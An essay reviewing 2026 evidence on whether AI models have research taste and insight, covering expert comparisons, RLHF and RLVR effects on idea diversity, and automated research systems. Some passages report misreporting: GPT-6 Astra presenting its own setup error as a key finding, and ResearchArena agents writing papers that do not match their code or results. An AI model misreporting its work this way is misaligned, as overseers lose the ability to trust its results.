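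But the experts did not invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined components and 8% changed a component. So the result is no evidence that models lack something the experts have. Anyone given forty hours on one GPU and a score to improve may have little reason to invent a new component.

In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on the score by withholding the practice data and the scoring method for four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts used for comparison had seen the scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would do against experts who had not. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for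 public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Deciding what to measure is closer to what people usually mean by taste, and the newer model was better at it.

Models are still clearly weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs together, while people usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to identify what caused an improvement.

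Predicting results is another part of good experimental judgement, because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after reading about earlier ones from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than one would expect from the doubling every three months.

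### Agreement with researchers

Much AI safety research has no score to improve. For instance, a team that wants to detect deception first has to decide what a model believes and intends. Baig and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, therefore used experienced researchers' preferences as their standard.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals in response to research questions, many of them reconstructed from proposals by people. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they were strongly confident in. The study compared each researcher with members of the other pair, so the rise was not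 just due to partners persuading each other.

For the final test, they kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that people agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers but only marginally better than chance. Its agreement rose to 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

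Random disagreement between researchers explains little of the gap. Suppose every pair has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently and equally often. If each is right with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement means q is about 0.87. A judge who was always right would then agree with a researcher 87% of the time, and a model that agreed 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. But the researchers' mistakes are probably not independent, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

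### What people went on to publish

Zhong and colleagues compared models with whole research communities. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, and had six language models search it and write more than 90,000 proposals. They then looked for papers published in those areas between January and August 2026 that matched the proposals.

Another model broke each paper and proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It then judged which parts a paper shared with similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. If a share p of the papers match another paper on a given part, that part has weight −log₂ p, which is 1 when half the papers match and 5 when one in 32 does.

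Researchers working independently often have different ideas too, so Zhong and colleagues set the human level by how often the 2026 papers matched each other. On average, models reached 18% of this level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Among the papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a topic for each proposal, its proposals shared a problem with 1.8% of the papers and an approach with 0.1%.

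One example concerns mixture-of-experts models, which waste time loading the parts of the network they need next. Researchers trained the component that chooses these parts to favor recently used ones. In one attempt, Qwen3.8-27B proposed nearly the same solution. In another, it proposed leaving the network unchanged and using software to predict which parts to load. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble finding a concrete approach than finding a direction.

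Each comparison used only 300 proposals, while some areas had thousands of papers, so part of the gap could come from the smaller number of proposals. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matches increased slowly and levelled off well below the human level. But the human level partly reflects researchers following trends. Someone who published in July could react to a paper from February, while the models had only the literature up to 2025, apart from anything newer in their training data.

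A lack of matches is also poor evidence of bad taste. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers who did not know where the documents came from gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest ratings of any model, close to those of the published papers. The reviewers rated only 16 proposals per model, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but a good measure of taste should not rank the worst-rated model first.

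The reviews themselves are more informative. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 0 to 100. The proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that matched no paper did worse than the others, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. However, reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from AI, and this suspicion may have affected their ratings. The papers also described work that people had carried out and chosen to publish, while nobody had tried the proposals.

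The six models were mostly small or medium-sized, so these results may not apply to the best models of December 2026. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also finds that models' ideas are less varied than people's and more often combine existing work.

### Real research work

Epoch AI tested stronger models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Such work from an employee would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

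Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments, much as in the comparison with published papers. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, where a good researcher would have suspected the setup first.

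In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 had improved to an average of 82%, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to choose among several attempts may not solve the problem.

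Another Epoch AI project gave agents a measurable goal but let them choose the method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. Matching a single successful paper is a demanding test, since most human researchers who set out to find such a technique would also fail.

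### Why the results differ

The strength of the models cannot explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 5.0 did about as well as the experts on the four tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment with hidden scores, but Baig and colleagues found that it was close to chance at judging proposals.

When a fixed problem has a quick, reliable score, a model can easily recover from mistakes. If it chooses a bad experiment, it loses some GPU time, sees a poor score and tries something else. A model that judges a proposal gets no such correction. In Epoch AI's tasks, models had no score to show them that their first drafts weren't good enough, which may be why they so often kept them. The drop when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score also suggests that this feedback helps, though the drop is uncertain.

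How a test measures success also matters. A measured score shows whether an experiment worked, but low agreement with people could mean that a model has either poor judgement or different priorities. The mistakes in Epoch AI's tasks show that models' judgement is sometimes plainly bad.

It is less clear which part of taste is weakest. In the comparison with published papers, models had more trouble with approaches than with problems, whereas in SnyderBench new models designed good studies but their research questions were weaker. This may be partly because two papers can share a broad problem far more easily than an exact approach. Political scientists also have a limited set of respected designs for showing cause and effect, which models can learn from textbooks, while a new method in AI may have no established design to follow.

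### Ideas that experts wrongly reject

The argument about insight concerns ideas that may look unpromising at first. A test that measures agreement with experts cannot reward a model for recognising a good idea that the experts reject. Suppose that researchers share a mistaken view about which proposal is better in 10 of 100 pairs. A judge who is right about every pair agrees with them on 90, while a judge who shares their mistake agrees on all 100. Training a model to do well on such a test would therefore train it to make the same mistake.

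Using only pairs that experts agree on makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the most interesting cases. Some researchers may see the value of a good but unusual proposal while others dismiss it, and the pair is then excluded from the test. Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter, since initial agreement was only 53%, but their result applies to proposals whose merits experienced researchers can mostly see.

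Comparing proposals with later papers has the same weakness as Mao's test of astronomy questions, because it counts an idea ahead of its time as a miss. Zhong and colleagues tried to catch such ideas by having unmatched proposals reviewed, but the reviewers came from the same kind of community and could have made the same mistake.

Measured outcomes avoid this problem because an experiment can succeed even if every expert expected it to fail. This is one reason to automate research first on problems with objective tests. Anthropic notes that many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, and cites an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous where people could misjudge their work and let errors pass. But ideas that work only at a larger scale can still fail in short experiments. To find out whether models can recognise good ideas that experts reject, someone would have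 to fund a sample of the rejected proposals and carry them out at a realistic scale.

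## Whether training makes models' ideas conventional

A model with good judgement would still miss most breakthroughs if it hardly ever proposed anything unusual. Sceptics have some reason to expect this, because developers train models to imitate existing text and then to give answers that people like (RLHF) or that a program can check (RLVR), none of which directly rewards originality. RLHF seems to make models' answers more alike, but researchers disagree about whether RLVR does too. Much of the evidence concerns only how often models give unusual answers, and a model that seldom gives one may still be able to.

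### What imitation does to rare ideas

In pre-training, a model's error on each fragment of text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If one writer in 1,000 responds to a problem with a certain idea, a perfectly trained model would do so about one time in 1,000. Pre-training therefore copies people's preference for conventional ideas but doesn't strengthen it. It also discourages the model from ruling anything out, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

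How likely a model is to produce an idea also depends on the prompt. Suppose an idea from fluid dynamics appears in one in 10,000 general discussions of how to speed up a neural network, but in one in 50 when specialists in fluid dynamics discuss the problem. Asking the model how such a specialist would approach the problem could make the idea 200 times as likely. Someone would have to think of asking about that field, or a program could go through a list of fields.

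After pre-training, developers usually train a model to imitate again, this time using examples of good answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and the examples, this can make the model's answers either less varied or more varied than those examples.

### How rewards change the odds

In RLHF, developers adjust the model to earn a high reward, but usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

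average of r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities and π the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Every answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

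Suppose an unusual idea starts out 500 times less likely than a conventional rival. The two become equally likely when exp(reward advantage/β) = 500, which requires an advantage of β·ln 500, or about 6.2β. With twice that advantage, the unusual idea becomes 500 times more likely than its rival.

The required advantage can be small. With β at 0.05, a value from an early experiment on RLHF, it is 0.31. In the usual model of preferences, people choose the answer with a reward advantage of d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is about 58% when d is 0.31. In theory, even a slight preference among raters for the unusual idea could therefore be enough.

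Training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. If an idea has a 0.001 probability of appearing in any one answer and developers sample 16 answers to a prompt, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. Otherwise, training compares only conventional answers and makes the best of them more likely, which leaves less probability for everything else. The unusual idea may then become too rare to appear. A long training run gives it more chances, since 100 sets of 16 answers would include it about 80% of the time if its probability stayed the same.

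*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with β at 0.05. The experiment compared two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, one trained to imitate people's summaries of Reddit posts and the other given RLHF as well. Each wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version wrote better summaries, but its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. There was no meaningful difference in how often each version's summaries contradicted one another.

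Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty. According to the formula, this should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but diversity fell further. Training had evidently not reached the theoretical solution, so the formula is a poor guide to how much variety remains after training. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model was small and the task, summarizing text, leaves little room for original ideas.

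### Raters who prefer the familiar

Raters' own preferences may also favour conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·ln π₀(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β).

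If α equals β, the exponent is 2. An idea that starts out 500 times less likely than an equally good alternative then ends up 250,000 times less likely. To end up equally likely, its real quality would have to be 12.4β higher than the alternative's.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer with the more predictable wording more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two pre-trained models measured the predictability.

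This is good evidence that raters like familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they dislike unfamiliar ideas, because an original proposal can be written in predictable words. Some of the more typical answers may also have been clearer, which is a good reason to prefer them.

The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. For example, the user asks once for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking five times for one joke. Even the most likely list contains five different jokes, whereas the most likely single joke is the same every time. The table shows average diversity across several models, with a maximum score of 100.

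| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain from verbalized sampling came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once. Even so, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered about two thirds of the diversity a model had before this later training. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, and a different prompt could bring it out.

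The extra variety also helped in a mathematics experiment. GPT-4.1 wrote sets of 1,000 competition problems, and a smaller model then trained on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the smaller model averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests. Its average fell to 26.1% with problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with problems written in lists and 32.7% when the lists included probabilities.

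### Whether different models have the same ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using models from several developers may give a company less variety than one would expect if each model had its own favourite answers. In their study, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations, 50 times per request. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

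In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarities are less striking than they look, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, so we can't tell whether models repeat one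 another more than people do.

The best-known example in the original study was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and sorted the 750 answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. They found 37 different comparisons in all, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

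However, 26 of the 37 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. When a model gave a single metaphor, it was a river 85% of the time. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models' first choice probably reflects what they read. The rarer comparisons show that models can come up with more than their first choice suggests, but the first choice still matters for a company that relies on many cheap attempts.

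### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters with an automatic check, which removes the effect of their preference for familiar ideas. But training can still reinforce only what the model produces, so it might just make the model better at finding answers it could already reach.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If RLVR raises the chance to 80% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other five, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more reliable but can solve fewer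 problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

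Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base models' correct answers to the hardest problems and found that, for most of these problems, at least one correct answer was reached by valid steps. On a test from a 2024 competition, a base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version solved. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

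Most of these experiments sampled eight answers per problem during training. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would appear in fewer than 1% of these sets of eight. Sampling 32 answers instead helped slightly. The experiments left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the penalty cannot have narrowed the models' range. Adding a small penalty lowered performance over 128 attempts, much as a stronger one had reduced diversity in the experiment with summaries.

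Later work challenges the idea that the base model sets a limit. NVIDIA reports that its ProRL method (2025), which continues RLVR for many more steps, could expand the range of problems that models solve, although performance can still level off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can go beyond their base model if developers order the training problems well.

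But even if a model learns to solve a problem that its base model failed in 256 attempts, RLVR may only have made a rare solution common. A base model with a one-in-1,000 chance on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

Researchers have also tried to explain why RLVR can narrow a model's range. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes this to overtraining. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines which problems are most at risk. The risk is greatest for problems the base model solves only occasionally, because training may settle on a wrong approach before a correct one turns up. The model has little to lose on problems it always fails, and it quickly receives rewards on problems it often solves. The paper's method protects the rare correct solutions but does not find new ones.

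Researchers who examine models' internal workings disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in RLVR but a clear one by the end, and interpreted this as RLVR building new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's answers but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two results concern different parts of the models, so both could be right.

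The dispute matters less for long problems, because making familiar steps more reliable can give a model a new ability in practice. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the proof about once in 24 attempts. In a sense the base model could already produce the proof, but nobody would have seen it do so. The experiments with 256 attempts cannot detect gains of this size on problems that remain hard after training.

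### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Most of this evidence concerns jokes, summaries and problems with known answers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared human and AI ideas for research on language models. They asked 49 researchers to write one proposal each and had an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Then 79 researchers, who did not know where the proposals came from, rated them from 1 to 10.

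The AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty, and the researchers' scored 4.84. This is evidence against the simple claim that models can produce only familiar-sounding ideas. But the researchers may not have submitted their best work. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their submitted idea at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The agent chose from a much larger pool. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, with instructions not to repeat earlier ones, but a similarity test left only about 200. The test may have been too strict, because it discarded any idea whose similarity to even one earlier idea passed a threshold. If 1% of pairs of different ideas passed that threshold by accident, the 300th idea would have about a 95% chance of matching an earlier one, even if it was new. The agent certainly repeated itself, but it may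 have had considerably more than 200 distinct ideas.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic of their choice, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

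| Score from 1 to 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for people's ideas. The AI ideas went from ahead to slightly behind, but with so few projects the final difference could be chance. One likely reason is that the agent had selected its best proposals by how good they looked on paper, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

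Carrying out an idea does not make it less original, so the fall in novelty scores probably means that reviewers judged novelty badly when they had only a proposal to read. A proposal may also sound new only because it is unfamiliar to the reviewer.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to search for earlier work with the same method. Most of the documents came from the agent in Si and colleagues' first study. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) closely copied an earlier method or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the overlap. The figure rises to 36% with the cases that the experts flagged but where those researchers could not be reached. The agent's own check for copying had removed only about 1% of its proposals.

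Gupta and Pruthi did not examine human proposals in the same way, so their result does not show that models copy more than researchers do. Some of the copying may also have come from the agent's prompts, which included summaries of published papers, rather than from training. Still, the result weakens the evidence from the high novelty scores. All three studies used models from 2024, so they provide little evidence about how original the best models of December 2026 are.

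### When rewards favour the unusual

Training with an automatic check can favour unusual answers, because a correct proof earns the same reward whether it is strange or ordinary. The classic example is AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo learned first from human games, then from millions of games against itself in which only winning was rewarded. It estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but played it anyway and won the game.

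Go is easier to explore than research. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, so a program can try even very unlikely moves and estimate where they lead. A language model has vastly more possible answers and mostly tries those to which it already assigns a high probability. Yue and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why RLVR had not produced new strategies like those that reinforcement learning found in games.

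The proofs of 2026 suggest that reasoning models can overcome this difficulty in mathematics. The unit distance proof took a route that specialists had found discouraging, which makes it hard to call that model's ideas conventional. But we don't know how often the model would have found the proof before RLVR, so we can't tell from its success whether RLVR creates new ideas or makes rare ones easier to reach.

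The rewards behind these successes also work only for questions that someone has already posed and whose answers a program can check. To train models to propose research directions, developers may have to rely on ratings from people or other models, which could again bias the models towards familiar ideas.

### Rare ideas and unreachable ones

If a model gives the same conventional answer 50 times, the probability of a better idea on each attempt may be one in 1,000 or one in a trillion. In the first case, 3,000 attempts would produce the idea about 95% of the time. In the second, repeating the request would almost certainly fail, but another prompt or a series of smaller steps might still produce it. An idea is out of reach in a stronger sense only if no practical prompt or sequence of steps makes it likely enough to appear.

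Hints can help tell these cases apart. If a model finds an idea after someone names the relevant field, it probably had the necessary knowledge and only needed to be pointed to it. If it needs most of the idea spelled out, the problem is more serious. Asking for lists is a mild version of this test, and it recovered much of the variety that later training had hidden. However, those experiments measured variety in creative writing, and it is much easier to come up with a new metaphor than a new theory.

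Even if a model can produce a breakthrough idea, finding it among the model's other proposals can take too long. If one proposal in 1,000 contains a breakthrough and a program can check them all, finding it may take an afternoon. If an expert has to spend an hour on each, checking them all takes about half a year of full-time work, and the expert may still reject the right one. A model's tendency to give conventional answers is therefore a bigger obstacle in open-ended research than in mathematics, even if the model is equally capable of unusual ideas in both.

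## What success at well-specified work shows about insight

Models do their best research where a program can check the answer, so most tests of their research ability use well-specified tasks. Premise 3 is that success on such tasks is little evidence that a model can reach insights. The 2026 results support this for engineering and for improving a given score, but less so for proving hard theorems. Even if premise 3 is true, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because faster incremental work could greatly speed up AI progress while people still supply the insights.

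### How far one success should change an estimate

A success is evidence of an ability only if a system with the ability is more likely to succeed than a system without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the success = odds before × P(success | insight) / P(success | no insight).

P(success | insight) is the chance that a system capable of insight would succeed, and P(success | no insight) is the chance that a system incapable of insight would. The first divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, success doesn't change the odds that the system is capable of insight.

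Suppose an observer gives a model a 20% chance of being capable of insight, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then makes a training program run 10% faster. If systems capable of insight would manage this 95% of the time and other systems 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and the observer's estimate rises to 20.9%. A hundred such successes would multiply the odds by more than 200 if they were independent. But a model that has sped up ten programs will probably speed up the eleventh whether or not it is capable of insight, so each further success adds almost no evidence.

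Now suppose the model proves a conjecture that specialists have failed to prove for decades. If a system capable of insight has a 5% chance on each attempt and any other system has a 0.5% chance, success on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 71%. But if the developers made 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% for a system capable of insight and 39% for any other. The ratio drops to 2.5, and the observer's estimate rises only to 39%. AI companies often leave out the number of attempts, as Tao complained, and without it the observer can't tell how much to raise the estimate.

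Nobody has measured these probabilities. The dispute over premise 3 is largely about how often a system without insight would succeed anyway, which depends on the task and on which part of insight is meant. A proof of a famous conjecture may be good evidence that a model can find a new way to reach a known goal, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can think of a new goal.

### Why the abilities might go together

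Incremental work and insight require many of the same skills. To have a useful idea about training, a researcher needs to know what others have tried, notice when a result is odd and tell a real effect from a bug. Engineers practise all of this daily. Many insights are also largely made up of smaller steps. The transformer, for example, came after several years of work on attention. A model that could reliably take each step might reach such an insight without any special kind of thinking.

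A third possibility is that one general ability underlies both well-specified work and insight. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and each new generation of models is better than the last at almost everything. If two abilities have a correlation of r, a system that is k standard deviations above average at one should be about rk standard deviations above average at the other. A system 3 standard deviations above average at programming would be about 2.4 above average at insight if r were 0.8, but only 0.6 if r were 0.2.

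It is hard to estimate r from past models. Later models are larger, and developers have trained them on more of everything, so scores on even unrelated tasks rise together. This pattern doesn't show what happens when a developer puts most of its effort into one kind of task.

Sceptics say that AI companies are doing this with proofs and code, which programs can check. Models' abilities are also very uneven, even within mathematics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They add that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only verifiable tasks.

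If they are right, success on verifiable tasks is becoming weaker evidence of insight, because heavier training on these tasks raises the chance that a system without insight will succeed at them. But showing that the gap is growing requires repeated measurements of open-ended work, which Kapoor and his co-authors have only begun to make. Scores on open-ended work can also rise quickly, as they did between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in Epoch AI's study, although no model met the standard for employees on any task.

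### Between a score and a concept

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AI could automate safety research, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them.

- Metric-driven research tries to improve a number, such as the time a training run takes.
- Normal research tests hypotheses by experiment, in a field whose members largely agree on what a good experiment is.
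- Conceptual research, such as asking what it would mean for a model to have a goal, has no score and no decisive experiment. People evaluate it mainly by thinking it through.

Premise 3 is most plausible if one imagines AI moving directly from metric-driven research to conceptual research. One reply to Carlsmith is that normal research already requires conceptual judgement. Researchers have to choose a hypothesis, decide what would count as evidence for it and recognise when an approach has failed. Companies want AI that can do normal research, so they have a commercial reason to develop this judgement in AI.

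Sceptics can also test this reply. If training on metrics does not develop conceptual judgement, models that excel at metric-driven research should do badly at normal research, and this should be visible long before anyone tests them on a new paradigm. Success at normal research would be much better evidence of insight than another high score. Automated research systems now provide some evidence of how well models do at it.

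### Systems with a score to beat

The most impressive results for metric-driven research come from Google's ScientistTwo (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The system tried to beat the published method on each of 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences.

1. It listed the method's weaknesses and wrote ideas for overcoming them, with the most novel first.
2. It tried the ideas on part of the benchmark, dropped or adjusted the weak ones and ran the rest on the full benchmark.
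3. It revised its ideas in the light of these results, then removed components of the best one to find out which of them helped.
4. It wrote a paper. A simulated reviewer criticised the draft, and the system ran more experiments in response.

ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Both figures exclude the 21 failures. Counting those as gains of zero lowers the average to about 20%.

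People had already done an important part of the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that they supplied the problems, the datasets and the measures of success. ScientistTwo also started from a working method with published code, and the people who wrote that code may have stopped improving it once they had enough for a paper. One such method, Engram, which removes chosen information from a language model, scored 0.705 overall. ScientistTwo's versions, LFR-Engram and FCD-Engram, scored 0.897 and 0.916, although one of the separate measures got worse. This is a substantial improvement within a line of work that people had started.

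A higher score also doesn't show what kind of thinking produced it. An earlier system, AutoSOTA, mostly adjusts settings, and its median gain over 105 papers was 2.7%. Nam and colleagues attribute ScientistTwo's larger gains to new methods. Yet on the four papers from one conference that both systems improved, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%. Four papers are too few to show which approach is better, but they show that adjusting settings can match new methods on some problems.

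Nam and colleagues also report that an automated reviewer from Stanford would accept 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, compared with 97% of the human-written papers in their sample that one conference had picked as spotlights. This is weak evidence of quality, because the same reviewer has scored another automated research system's papers higher than human experts did. In *FARS* (2026), which describes that system, the reviewer gave the papers an average score of 5.00, while human experts gave them 3.23.

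Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the Stanford reviewer's reviews with the decisions of ICLR, a leading AI conference. They judged that the reviews favoured accepting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. Accepted papers were therefore about 1.5 times as likely as rejected ones to get a favourable review. Since ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, a favourable review raises the chance that a paper is good enough for ICLR from 32% to only 41%.

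### Systems that had to design the research

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, produced the field's best-known early success. The first version worked from a code template that Sakana AI supplied, but later versions could work without one. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Nature* and reported that one of its papers had scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the researchers had submitted three papers, and the other two fell short. The successful paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and none of the three was close to the standard of the main conference.

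Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test, ResearchArena, in which three commercial agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, such as computer vision and operating systems. In each attempt, the agent had to find an idea, test it and write a paper. None of the resulting 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. When Zhang and colleagues compared the papers with the agents' files, they found three common failures.

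| Agent | Paper did not match the code or results | Too few experiments to support the claims | Agent did not carry out its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

More computing power did not help Codex. When it repeated its machine-learning projects on eight newer GPUs, its average score from reviewers with access to the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

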